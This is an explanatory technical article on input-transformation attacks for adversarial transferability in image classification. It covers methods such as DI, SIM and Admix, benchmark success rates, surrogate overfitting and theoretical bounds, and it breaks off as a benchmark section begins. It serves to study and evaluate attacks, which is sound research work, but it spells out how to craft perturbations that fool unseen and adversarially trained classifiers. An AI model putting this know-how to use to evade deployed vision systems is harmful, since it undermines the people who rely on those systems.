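# Do input-transformation attacks improve adversarial transfer in general, or only from the surrogate they were tested on?

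## How the attacks work and what overfitting to the surrogate means

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In image classification, small changes to pixel values, usually too faint for a person to notice, make a neural network mislabel a photograph it would otherwise label correctly. Researchers have studied such images on deep networks since 2014, partly to measure how well classifiers withstand attack and partly because the failures give clues about what the networks have learned.

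An image that fools one network often fools another with different weights, or even a different architecture. This property is called transferability, and attacks that rely on it are transfer attacks. The surrogate is the network whose gradients the attacker uses to make the image. The target, often called the victim, is the network the attacker then tries to fool with the finished image, without having used its gradients or outputs. When the surrogate and target are the same network, the attack is a white-box attack. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023) surveys 164 attacks on classifiers whose internals the attacker cannot see. Many of those attacks refine the image by querying the target and using its outputs. A transfer attack gets no such feedback, so its success depends on what the surrogate and target have in common.

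Input-transformation attacks, a family that began in 2018, aim to improve transfer from a single surrogate. At each step they alter the image (for example, by resizing it, dimming it, mixing it with another, or shuffling its parts), compute the surrogate's gradient on the altered copies, and use that gradient in place of the one for the unaltered image. Papers on these attacks report large improvements, mostly from a handful of surrogates. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the technique and how much from those surrogates.

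Pixel values in an ordinary image run from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, limits how much an attack may change each value. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a common budget is 16/255, so no colour value may change by more than about 6% of its range. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong label. Input transformations are usually tested with untargeted attacks.

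The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of adversarial images that a network misclassifies. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a February 2026 benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, compute it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{s\to t}=\frac{1}{|A_s|}\sum_{x_i^{adv}\in A_s}\mathbb{1}\left[f_t(x_i^{adv})\neq y_i\right],$$

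where $A_s$ is the set of images made on surrogate $s$, $f_t$ is the target, $y_i$ is the correct label, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. White-box success is the same quantity with the surrogate as its own target.

The formula doesn't specify which images go into $A_s$. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, distinguish three choices: all the test images, only those that the target classifies correctly before the attack, or only those that both surrogate and target classify correctly before the attack. The resulting success rates differ by whole percentage points. If all images are included, an image that the target would have misclassified anyway counts as a success for the attack.

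### From one step to many

A classifier has a loss $L(f(x),y)$, a number that grows as the classifier's answer moves away from the correct label $y$. All the attacks here increase this loss by changing the pixels of the input $x$ while keeping the weights fixed, whereas training reduces it by adjusting the weights. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ indicates, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value increases the loss.

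The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once:

$$x^{adv}=x+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f_s(x),y)\right).$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel moves up or down by the whole budget. This would be the best possible step if the loss were linear in the pixels. Over a distance of 16/255 it is not, so the change in loss often differs from the linear estimate given by the gradient.

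The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes $T$ small steps of size $\alpha$, often $\epsilon/T$, and computes a fresh gradient each time:

$$x_{t+1}^{adv}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t^{adv}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f_s(x_t^{adv}),y)\right)\right\},\qquad x_0^{adv}=x.$$

The clip operation moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. With $\epsilon=16/255$ and ten steps, the step size $\alpha$ is 1.6/255. Because I-FGSM can follow the curvature of the surrogate's loss, it almost always fools the surrogate.

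Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a memory of earlier steps. Their attack, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\cdot g_t+\frac{\nabla_x L(f_s(x_t^{adv}),y)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(f_s(x_t^{adv}),y)\rVert_1}$$

and moves the image by $\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$. Dividing by the sum of absolute values puts the gradients of different steps on a common scale, since their raw sizes vary a good deal. The decay factor $\mu$ is usually 1, which makes $g$ a plain sum of all the normalised gradients so far. A direction that recurs from step to step builds up in that sum, and a direction that keeps flipping cancels itself. MI-FGSM is therefore already a form of gradient averaging, over steps and not over copies, and it is the base to which most input transformations are added and against which papers usually measure them.

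### Gradients from altered copies

An input-transformation attack replaces the gradient in these rules with a mean over $n$ altered copies of the current image:

$$\bar g_t=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\left(f_s(T_i(x_t^{adv})),y\right).$$

Each $T_i$ is a transformation, usually partly random. The attack computes the gradient through $T_i$ back to the pixels of the untransformed image, so most attacks use differentiable transformations. After each step, the attack discards the transformed copies, so the target receives only the original photograph plus a perturbation, with no resizing or shuffling.

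In *Learning to Learn Transferable Attack*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2021) extended the average to cover altered surrogates as well as altered images. They did so because a perturbation can overfit both to the surrogate and to one particular pattern of input data. Pure input transformations change only the input, but they can also be seen as varying the model. The surrogate preceded by a transformation, $f_s(T_i(\cdot))$, is itself a slightly different classifier, so averaging over transformed copies resembles attacking a small ensemble. However, these classifiers all share the same weights, and the construction doesn't guarantee that the target resembles any of them.

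*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first attack of this kind, input diversity (DI, also written DIM). At each step, with probability $p$, DI resizes the image to a random size and pads it with zeros at random positions; otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. The original experiments set $p$ to 0.5, chose a random side length between 299 and 330 pixels, and padded the image to 330 pixels per side. DI is a degenerate case of the general formula, with $n = 1$. Xie and colleagues state that they take no expectation within a step, so any averaging happens across steps, mainly when momentum adds up the gradients.

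The translation-invariant method (TIM, 2019) approximates the mean gradient over shifted copies of the image. Shifting an image shifts its gradient by roughly the same amount, so TIM computes one gradient, on the unshifted image, and blurs it with a fixed kernel. The scale-invariant method (SIM, 2020) instead computes gradients on five copies of the image at each step and averages them. The copies are made by dividing the pixel values by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which dims the image without changing its dimensions.

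Admix, from Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Admix*, extends SIM by adding to each copy a faint trace of a photograph from another category while keeping the original label. Its mean gradient is

$$\bar g_{t+1}=\frac{1}{m_1 m_2}\sum_{x'\in X'}\sum_{i=0}^{m_1-1}\nabla_x L\left(f_s(\gamma_i(x_t^{adv}+\eta x')),y\right),$$

with $m_2=3$ added photographs, $m_1=5$ brightness scales $\gamma_i=1/2^i$, and a mixing strength $\eta$ of 0.2. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives SIM back.

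Later attacks alter the image more heavily. Spectrum simulation (SSA or SSM, 2022) converts the image into spatial frequencies with a discrete cosine transform, perturbs and rescales those frequencies at random, and converts the result back. The structure-invariant attack (SIA, 2023) splits the image into blocks and applies a separate random transformation to each, which changes the parts but keeps the overall layout. Block shuffle and rotation (BSR, 2024) also splits the image into blocks, then rotates and reorders them.

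The attacks also differ in how much computation they need. With ten steps, MI-FGSM, DI and TIM each require ten gradient computations per image, SIM with five copies requires fifty, and Admix in the configuration above requires 150.

### An image can overfit its surrogate

More steps make an attack stronger on the surrogate, but in the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, they make I-FGSM weaker on other networks. The team made 1,000 adversarial images on ResNet-50, a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the picture), with a budget of 16/255, and tested them on seven networks the attack never used. Three are convolutional (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3). The other four (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) are vision transformers or close relatives, which cut the picture into patches and learn how the patches relate.

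| Attack success rate (%) on | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 49.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 | 57.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2 | 33.6 | 53.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8 | 17.7 | 37.4 |
| ViT | 11.9 | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| PiT | 14.1 | 11.7 | 22.5 |
| Visformer | 18.7 | 14.4 | 26.2 |
| Swin | 19.4 | 15.7 | 28.1 |

Going from one step to ten doubles success on the surrogate, from 49.2% to 99.6%, but lowers it on every other network in the table. On ViT it falls from 11.9% to 7.5%. The one-step FGSM images fool VGG-16 slightly more often than they fool ResNet-50, the surrogate they were made on, so they probably don't exploit anything specific to ResNet-50.

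FGSM also transfers better than I-FGSM to all five defended targets in the benchmark. The printed averages are 30.3% for FGSM and 27.7% for I-FGSM, but they include the surrogate as one of thirteen networks. The gap is wider over the other twelve, where FGSM averages 28.7% and I-FGSM averages 21.7%.

This is example-level overfitting, in which an adversarial image exploits features that only its surrogate has. In 2017, Dong and colleagues described FGSM as underfitting the surrogate, because its assumption that the loss is linear fails at large distances. They described I-FGSM as overfitting the surrogate, because it greedily climbs into poor local maxima of the surrogate's loss. In their table, FGSM transfers better than I-FGSM for 22 of the 24 pairs of different networks. Both exceptions have Inception-v3 as the target and a close relative, Inception-v4 or Inception-ResNet-v2, as the surrogate.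 Perhaps more of the features an attack exploits are shared when the surrogate and target belong to the same family of architectures. The exceptions disappeared when Xie and colleagues used a budget of 15/255 and smaller steps, and FGSM transferred better for all 24 of their pairs.

Differences in perturbation size slightly complicate the comparison. FGSM moves practically every pixel by the full budget, while I-FGSM moves a pixel that far only if all ten steps push it the same way, so its images usually contain less total change. Some of FGSM's lead on unseen networks may therefore come from larger perturbations rather than a less specialised direction. Momentum makes the steps agree more often, so it would also push more pixels to the edge of the budget. Even so, I-FGSM's smaller perturbations are fitted to ResNet-50, since they fool it almost every time and ViT hardly at all.

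Some of the low rates also include errors that the attack did not cause. The benchmark's adversarially trained target (a network trained on both adversarial and ordinary images) misclassifies 40.0% of the FGSM images, 39.7% of the I-FGSM images and 40.6% of the MI-FGSM images. These rates are nearly the same across the three attacks, which suggests that the network would misclassify most of those images without any perturbation. The same may be true, on a smaller scale, of the 7.5% on ViT.

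MI-FGSM still fools the surrogate and transfers better than FGSM to all seven undefended targets, so an attack can transfer better without becoming less successful on the surrogate. The idea behind input transformations grew out of this observation and an analogy with training. Wang and colleagues explain in the Admix paper that earlier work on SIM compared making an adversarial image to training a model, and transfer to generalisation. The pixels correspond to the weights, the surrogate to the training data, and the target to the held-out test data. Resizing, cropping and flipping training images makes the training set more varied and reduces overfitting. By analogy, transforming the image during an attack should reduce overfitting to the surrogate.

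The results in the DI paper look like the effect of a regulariser, which causes a small loss on the fitted data and a large improvement on other data. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, adding DI to I-FGSM lowers white-box success from 97.9% to 95.8% and raises success on Inception-v3 from 22.2% to 46.5%. The analogy to data augmentation is limited, because augmentation in training enriches a sample that already has many thousands of examples. An attack on one surrogate has a sample of only one network, and resizing the image doesn't add another.

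### What a gain measures

For a surrogate $s$, a target $t$ and a transformation $T$, the gain is

$$D_T(s,t)=\mathrm{ASR}_{s\to t}(\text{with }T)-\mathrm{ASR}_{s\to t}(\text{without }T),$$

in percentage points, with the images, the budget, the base attack and the step count held fixed. Jiang and Chen use this definition for DI. It can be negative. It also belongs to a pair of networks, and the tables in the DI paper show how much that matters. With MI-FGSM as the base and Inception-v3 as the surrogate, DI raises success on Inception-v4 from 36.6% to 63.9%, a gain of 27.3 points. On an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 it raises success from 4.7% to 7.0%, a gain of 2.3 points. If ResNet-152 takes over as the surrogate, the gain on that same defended target is 10.0 points. A claim that DI "improves transfer by so many points" is an average over some collection of such pairs, and a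 different collection gives a different number.

DI's gain also depends on the base attack. DI improves transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 by 20.7 points when added to I-FGSM without momentum, and by 27.3 points with momentum. The gain is larger with momentum, even though momentum already does some of the averaging, because DI draws only one random copy at each step and momentum combines those copies into something like an average.

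The measured gain also depends on which images are counted. Jiang and Chen tested DI from a standard ResNet-50 to four other architectures and found an average gain of 14.6 points over all images, but 18.0 points over images that each target classified correctly before the attack. Most of the difference arises because images that the target gets wrong with or without the transformation add nothing to the gain, but still count in the denominator when all images are included.

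### Three explanations, and a second kind of overfitting

Suppose a paper reports a 15-point gain from a new transformation, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The gain has at least three possible explanations.

One explanation is that averaging removes noise. The surrogate's gradient at a given image combines a component that many networks would share with one specific to this network at these exact pixel values. Small changes to the image scramble the specific component but leave the shared one mostly intact, so averaging the gradients over altered copies keeps the shared component and cancels much of the other. Networks trained on the same task largely agree on what matters in a photograph. If that agreement is what survives the averaging, the benefit should extend well beyond the surrogates in the original test.

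Another is surrogate dependence, meaning that the gain may need a particular kind of surrogate or a target that resembles it. Jiang and Chen report that DI improves transfer from standard networks, which are trained on ordinary images, but often reduces it from robust networks, which are trained on adversarial images. Papers can also credit an attack with transfer that comes from the choice of surrogate. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that the surrogate alone can produce a high transfer rate, and concludes that the usual test from a single ordinary ResNet-50 can overestimate genuine transferability.

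The remaining possible explanation is the test protocol, which can favor a new attack through extra compute, better tuning or a weak baseline. An attack that computes fifteen gradients per step may beat one that computes a single gradient because of the extra computation, not its image transformation. Its designers may also have tuned its settings carefully while running competing attacks on their defaults. When Suya and colleagues gave one paper's baseline the same resources as the new attack, the paper's claim of superiority no longer held. For transfer attacks, they recommend comparing by running time, because attacks with equal iteration counts can require very different amounts of computation. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues also note that several input-transformation papers compared their attacks with gradient-based ones, although input-transformation attacks often perform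 better as a class.

These accounts can all be partly right about the same result. In particular, an attack can work by removing noise and its gain can still depend on the surrogate, because surrogates differ in how noisy their gradients are. Averaging removes more noise from a gradient that swings widely under tiny changes to the image than from one that is already steady. When the gradient is steady, there is little noise to remove, but altering the input still changes the gradient's direction. Jiang and Chen suggest this as a possible explanation for why DI harms robust surrogates.

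The attack method itself can also overfit. Method-level overfitting means that an attack's advantage over its rivals holds only for the surrogates, targets and settings on which its designers developed it. It arises when designers try several ideas and keep the one that transfers best among the networks they have. Xie and colleagues also tried rotating and flipping the image, but settled on resizing and padding because that gave the best transfer. Wang and colleagues started Admix from plain mixup, which blends two images and their labels, treating both images alike. On Inception-v3, mixup cut white-box success from 100.0% to 71.8% and changed transfer to three other standard networks by between −1.3 and +3.3 points, so they redesigned the blend. Choosing a method this way is sensible, but it uses the networks as validation data, and a method chosen for its validation score tends to score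 somewhat worse elsewhere.

The early papers used nearly the same networks. The momentum attack in 2017, DI in 2018 and Admix in 2021 all reported single-surrogate results from Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and one deep ResNet (152 layers in the first two papers, 101 in the third), and tested them on those four plus the same three adversarially trained networks. Admix also tested nine more defences, using images made on several surrogates at once. All four surrogates are convolutional networks with standard training, and three use Inception modules. Using four surrogates is better than using one, but these four are so similar that a transformation suited to their shared properties would have looked general in every table.

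An attack can overfit in this sense even when its images do not. In an invented example, attack A gains 15 points from ResNet-50 to some target, and attack B gains 10. From a different surrogate to the same target, A gains 2 points and B gains 6. In all four measurements, the images depend less on the surrogate's peculiarities than images from the base attack do, so the noise-removal explanation may well be true of every image. But A is the better attack only from ResNet-50, and a paper that tested only that surrogate would have reported A's advantage as a finding about A. Testing more targets would not have helped, because the ranking changed with the surrogate. If A's gain from the second surrogate were negative, even the weaker claim that A beats using no transformation would depend on the surrogate.

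## What theory says about averaging gradients over transformed images

Making an adversarial image can be compared to training a model, with the surrogates as the training sample and the targets as the unseen data. If the comparison holds, the theory of why trained models generalize to new data might also predict when an attack's gain carries over to new networks.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, by Guo, Liu and colleagues, treats transfer as the counterpart of generalisation, with the roles of images and models swapped. Research on generalisation tries to enlarge the set of images that one model classifies correctly, while research on transfer tries to enlarge the set of models that one image fools. Data augmentation makes extra images from those in the training set, so its counterpart would make extra models from the surrogate, which Guo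 and colleagues call model augmentation.

Averaging gradients over transformed images treats the surrogate combined with each transformation as an extra model. This should help transfer only if the extra models can stand in for real ones. A flipped photograph of a dog is still a photograph that a camera could have taken, but it is less obvious that ResNet-50 applied to a shrunken image behaves like a network that somebody could have trained.

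### Does a transformed input act as a new model?

Guo and colleagues argue that it does, roughly, because good classifiers are all close to one another. They score a classifier $h$ by its average loss over ordinary photographs,

$$F(h)=\int L(h(x),y)\,p(x)\,dx,$$

and define the distance between two classifiers as $|F(h_1)-F(h_2)|$. The surrogate and the target both classify well, so both have an average loss below some small number $a$, and the distance between them is also below $a$. The target therefore lies in a neighbourhood of the surrogate. Ideally an attacker would sample models from that neighbourhood. Since nobody knows how to do so directly, Guo and colleagues sample virtual models instead, either by putting a transformation in front of the surrogate or by adding a fixed perturbation to its input.

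The weak point is the distance, which is zero for any two classifiers with the same average loss, even if they fail on different photographs and have unrelated gradients. The average is also taken over ordinary photographs, so it doesn't measure how either classifier responds to adversarial ones. For added perturbations, Guo and colleagues prove that the virtual model stays close to the surrogate if the surrogate's output changes at a limited rate. This doesn't imply that the virtual model resembles the target.

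A hypothetical linear surrogate shows how averaging can fail. Suppose the surrogate scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixels, so its gradient is the pattern of weights. Shifting the image (with wrap-around at the edges) shifts that pattern. A shift doesn't change the strength of any spatial frequency in the pattern, so a frequency missing from the weights is also missing from every shifted copy. The averaged gradient will therefore lack that frequency however many shifts are used, even if the target relies on it.

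Real networks are less restricted, because a resized image activates different units and can produce a gradient with patterns that the original gradient lacked. Even so, every virtual model uses the features that one network learned, and real targets may have learned different ones.

Guo and colleagues' experiments give some indirect evidence. Their attack, OPS, uses ordinary augmentations, brightness scaling, DI-style resizing and random perturbations. They varied the number of altered copies per step from 1 to 900. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, success on ViT rose from 58.7% with 25 copies to 71.2% with 100 and 76.3% with 900. Success levelled off at around 20 draws of each kind, or about 400 copies. On DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, success was already 98.6% with 25 copies.

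So the virtual models carry a lot of information about a transformer. Extra copies make the average over virtual models more precise. Once the results level off, the average is precise enough that the remaining failures must have another cause. The perturbation budget may be too small to fool ViT on those images, or ViT may differ from ResNet-18 in ways that no transformation of ResNet-18 reproduces.

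The team's results on 3D point clouds include a clearer exception. With the network PointNet as the surrogate, more computation raised success on most targets until it levelled off. On Point-PN, which comes from work on classifiers without learned parameters, more computation lowered success even though it gave a better average over virtual models. A direct test would check whether the gradients of transformed surrogates spread out in the directions in which real targets' gradients differ from the surrogate's.

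### Bounds that treat networks as the sample

Generalisation theory usually bounds the gap between a model's loss on its training sample and its loss on the population that the sample came from. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, swap the roles of data and models to get a bound for attacks that use several surrogates at once. They assume that the weights $\theta$ of surrogates and targets come from one distribution $P$. An image $x$ then has a population loss and an empirical loss over $N$ surrogates:

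$$L_P(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\left[L(f_\theta(x),y)\right],\qquad L_E(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(f_{\theta_i}(x),y).$$

The attacker wants the image $x^*$ with the highest population loss within the budget, but can only find the image $x$ with the highest empirical loss. Yao and colleagues call the shortfall, $L_P(x^*)-L_P(x)$, the transferability error. It splits into three differences:

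$$\left[L_P(x^*)-L_E(x^*)\right]+\left[L_E(x^*)-L_E(x)\right]+\left[L_E(x)-L_P(x)\right].$$

The middle one can't be positive, because $x$ maximises the empirical loss. Each of the others is at most the largest gap between $L_P$ and $L_E$ on any input, so the transferability error is at most twice that gap. Yao and colleagues then bound the gap, and conclude that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

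$$L_P(x^*)-L_P(x)\le 4\mathcal{R}_N+\sqrt{\frac{18\gamma\beta^2}{N}\ln\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}H_\alpha^{1/\alpha}}{\delta}}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the largest value the loss can take, $\alpha$ is any number above 1, and $\gamma=\alpha/(\alpha-1)$. The term $\mathcal{R}_N$ is a Rademacher complexity. Each surrogate's loss gets a random plus or minus sign, and $\mathcal{R}_N$ is the largest signed average that any input can reach, averaged over the random signs. It is large when, for almost any subset of the surrogates, some input fools that subset but not the rest. For simple fully connected networks, Yao and colleagues show that their upper bound on $\mathcal{R}_N$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ and grows with the size of the weights. The last term, $H_\alpha$, is a Hellinger integral, which measures how strongly the surrogates' weights depend on one another and equals 1 if they are independent.

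The bound supports using more surrogates and less dependent ones, but it is almost uninformative for a single surrogate. For a loss between 0 and 1 and $\delta=0.05$, the transferability error can't exceed 1, yet with $N=1$ the square-root term is above 9.5 for every choice of $\alpha$. Bringing that term below 1 takes about 92 surrogates, even if they are fully independent.

Counting transformed copies as extra surrogates violates the theorem's conditions. The copies all have the same weights, which independently drawn networks would practically never have, so $H_\alpha$ is infinite. If we instead hold the weights fixed and treat only the transformations as random, the copies are independent and the bound applies, but it covers only further transformed copies of the same surrogate. With enough copies, it would guarantee that an adversarial image made on ResNet-50 still fools ResNet-50 after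 new random resizing, but not that it fools ViT.

Yao and colleagues also give an exact decomposition of the population loss. For a squared loss, it is the squared error of the average prediction, which they call vulnerability, plus the variance of the predictions across models, which they call diversity. More variance means less transferability error, but this is the variance across the population of real models, and disagreement among transformed copies of one surrogate doesn't change it. In their step-by-step attacks on small networks, the variance was also about ten times smaller than the loss, so it contributed little.

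The assumption that surrogate and target come from the same distribution is hard to defend when the surrogate is a convolutional network and the target is a transformer. Yao and colleagues say that redefining the space of models extends their theorem to targets from a different distribution, but the bound above has no term for the difference between the distributions. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) add such a term in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*. They give surrogates and targets separate distributions, and use ResNet-50 and ViT as an example of a pair for which the usual assumption fails.

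Their risk $R$ measures the attack's failure, so lower is better for the attacker. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $K$ surrogates,

$$R_{\mathrm{target}}(x)\le \hat R(x)+\left[\max_{\lVert e\rVert_2\le b}\hat R(x+e)-\hat R(x)\right]+\frac{1}{c_1}\Delta+c_2r+C_K.$$

The first term, $\hat R(x)$, is the average failure on the surrogates the attacker actually has. The bracket is the sharpness, or how much worse the attack can get if the image moves by a distance of up to $b$. It is small when the image sits in a flat region of the surrogates' loss. The discrepancy $\Delta$ compares the surrogate and target distributions, but only on images whose average failure over the surrogate distribution is at most $r$. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ trade the discrepancy off against $r$. The remaining term corrects for having a finite number of surrogates:

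$$C_K=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{d}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{\epsilon^2}{b^2}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{\log K}{d}}\right)^2\right)+\log\frac{K}{\delta}+\tilde{O}(1)}{2(K-1)}},$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values, $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and $\tilde{O}(1)$ stands for lower-order terms.

The bound is undefined with one surrogate, because $K-1$ is zero, and can be very loose with a few. If $b$ equals the budget and the image has 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, $C_K$ stays above 1 until $K$ passes about 26,000. A larger $b$ reduces $C_K$ but widens the search in the sharpness term.

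An attacker could again count transformed copies of one network as the $K$ surrogates. More copies would then reduce $C_K$, and averaging might move the image into a flatter region. But more copies would not reduce $\Delta$, which would compare real targets with transformed versions of a single network. A transformation lowers $\Delta$ only if it makes the surrogate behave more like the targets, an assumption the virtual-model argument relied on without support.

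The discrepancy term $\Delta$ also contains nearly all the information about transfer. In the simplest version of the bound, which uses total variation and a loss between 0 and 1, $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the average target loss and the average surrogate loss on any image that fools the surrogates well enough. With $c_1=1$ and no $c_2r$ term, failure on targets is at most failure on surrogates plus the largest possible difference between them, which is true almost by definition. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can't compute $\Delta$ without access to the targets, so they use it as a guide for choosing diverse surrogates.

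### When averaging should help and when it should hurt

Jiang and Chen examine how resizing affects a single surrogate's gradient. In Proposition 1, they try to explain why DI helps standard surrogates and often harms robust ones.

Write the surrogate's gradient at an image as $h=v+\eta$. The signal $v$ is fixed. The noise $\eta$ averages to zero and has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the $d$ pixel values, with no correlation between them. The signal-to-noise ratio is

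$$\rho=\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{d\sigma^2},$$

so at $\rho=1$ the signal and the noise contribute equally to the gradient's average squared length.

The model treats resizing as a fixed matrix $M$ that acts on signal and noise alike. The attack averages $n$ resized copies, each with its own independent noise. Three constants describe the result:

- $c=\cos(Mv,v)$ measures how far resizing turns the signal. A value of 1 means no turn at all, and lower values mean more bias.
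- $g=\lVert Mv\rVert^2/\lVert v\rVert^2$ is the signal's squared length after resizing, as a fraction of what it was before.
- $\kappa=\mathrm{tr}(MM^\top)/(dn)$ is the noise power left after resizing and averaging, also as a fraction of what it was before. It falls in proportion to $1/n$.

Jiang and Chen then need a measure of how good a direction is for attacking the target. They assume that the target is most vulnerable along $v$ itself, and define the quality $Q$ as the component of the average gradient along $v$ divided by the gradient's root-mean-square length. Without resizing, that component is $\lVert v\rVert$ and the mean squared length is $\lVert v\rVert^2+d\sigma^2$. With resizing, the component is $c\sqrt{g}\,\lVert v\rVert$ and the mean squared length is $g\lVert v\rVert^2+\kappa d\sigma^2$. Squaring the quality and dividing through by $d\sigma^2$ gives

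$$Q_{\mathrm{plain}}^2=\frac{\rho}{\rho+1},\qquad Q_{\mathrm{resized}}^2=\frac{c^2\rho}{\rho+\kappa/g}.$$

Resizing helps when the second is larger, that is, when $c^2(\rho+1)>\rho+\kappa/g$. Collecting the terms in $\rho$ gives the crossover:

$$\rho<\rho^*=\frac{c^2-\kappa/g}{1-c^2}.$$

The result requires $c>0$ and $\kappa/g<c^2<1$. Averaging removes enough noise to outweigh the change in the signal's direction only below the threshold, because above it there is too little noise to remove.

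For example, if $c=0.95$ and $\kappa/g=0.05$, then $c^2=0.9025$ and the threshold is $0.8525/0.0975$, or about 8.7. Averaging raises the quality of a noisy surrogate with $\rho=1$ from 0.71 to 0.93, but lowers that of a steady one with $\rho=50$ from 0.99 to 0.95.

The threshold depends far more on the turn than on the number of copies. Infinitely many copies would reduce $\kappa/g$ to zero but raise the threshold only from 8.7 to 9.3. Increasing $c$ from 0.95 to 0.99 would raise the threshold to about 47, and decreasing $c$ to 0.80 would lower the threshold to about 1.6. In this model, averaging over more copies can't fix a badly biased transformation.

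Part of the result is nearly self-evident, as Jiang and Chen note. If a gradient has no noise and already points in the best direction, anything that turns it must make it worse. The less obvious part is that averaging switches between helping and hurting at exactly one point, so a surrogate's signal-to-noise ratio would be enough to tell which side of that point it is on.

That conclusion rests heavily on the assumption about the target. No property of the target appears in the threshold, so the proposition predicts the same sign of gain on every target. Jiang and Chen relax this in Proposition 2, where the target's vulnerable direction is an arbitrary unit vector $u$ that has a positive cosine with the signal both before and after resizing. The factor $c^2$ in the comparison then becomes

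$$\Gamma=\left(\frac{\cos(Mv,u)}{\cos(v,u)}\right)^2.$$

Averaging helps at every signal-to-noise ratio if resizing turns the signal towards $u$. If resizing turns it away, $\Gamma$ is below 1 and averaging reduces transfer from a noise-free surrogate. Suppose the original signal has a cosine of 0.30 with the vulnerable directions of two targets, and resizing changes it to 0.33 for one and 0.27 for the other. The first target gives $\Gamma=1.21$, so averaging always helps. The second gives $\Gamma=0.81$, so with $\kappa/g=0.05$, averaging helps only when $\rho$ is below 4. A surrogate with $\rho=10$ would therefore gain on the first target and lose on the second. When the target's direction can vary, whether averaging helps depends on both the surrogate and the target.

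### The prediction that failed

Jiang and Chen also tried to turn the theory into a prediction for individual surrogates. DI draws a new random resize at every step, so they used Proposition 3, which replaces the fixed matrix with random transformations. Resizing then helps when

$$c^2(1+\rho)>\left(1+\frac{w}{ng}\right)\rho+\frac{t}{ng},$$

where $c$ and $g$ now refer to the average transformation, $w$ is the variance that the random resizing adds to the signal (relative to the signal's squared length), and $t$ is the factor by which a single transformation multiplies the noise power. They estimated these constants from 20 transformed gradients per image, froze the resulting rule, and scored it on seven surrogates that they had not used as attack sources before.

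The rule predicted that DI would reduce transfer from all seven surrogates, including Swin-B, the only one without a finite threshold. Instead, DI raised transfer from the five standard surrogates by between 9.8 and 23.3 points. The prediction was correct only for the two adversarially trained surrogates, and for one of them the measured reduction was just 0.8 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

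Jiang and Chen attribute the failure to how they connected the theory to the attack, and conclude that it doesn't refute Proposition 3. The attack uses one transformed gradient per step and applies the transformation with probability 0.8, whereas the estimates used 20 gradients and always applied it. The estimates also counted some of the variance twice. When Jiang and Chen redid the calculation with one gradient per step, only one of the seven surrogates had a finite crossover.

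The proposition is algebraically correct, but the mismatch in the number of gradients can't explain the wrong predictions. With infinitely many copies, the most favourable case for averaging, the terms containing $n$ vanish and the condition for DI to help becomes $c^2>\rho/(1+\rho)$. The estimated $c$ for the five standard surrogates runs from 0.18 to 0.51, and for each of them $\rho/(1+\rho)$ is at least three times $c^2$. With these estimates, the model predicts that DI reduces transfer from all five, however many copies are averaged.

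Those values of $c$ mean that resizing turned the surrogate's signal by roughly 60 to 80 degrees, yet transfer still improved. That is hard to explain if the targets are most vulnerable in the direction of the surrogate's own signal. Their vulnerable directions may lie closer to the resized gradient than to the original one, as Proposition 2 allows. The estimates of $c$ may also be poor, or a gradient measured at the unaltered photograph may poorly predict how a ten-step attack behaves.

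The linear model of resizing fails a separate check. Jiang and Chen compared the averaged DI gradient with the result of applying the resize operation to the original gradient. On the 13 surrogates where they could make this comparison, the difference between the two was 1.04 to 1.28 times as long as the original gradient. They differ because DI computes a new gradient at the resized image, where the network's units respond differently, while the linear model only filters the gradient from the original image. Jiang and Chen therefore claim only that a crossover is possible under a simplified model, and they set the cut-off in their practical rule for switching DI on or off by experiment.

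## What benchmarks with one surrogate and many targets show

Theory left open whether input transformations increase or decrease transfer, but a benchmark can measure their effect for the networks it includes. The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers 19 input-transformation attacks, all run from one surrogate against the same targets.

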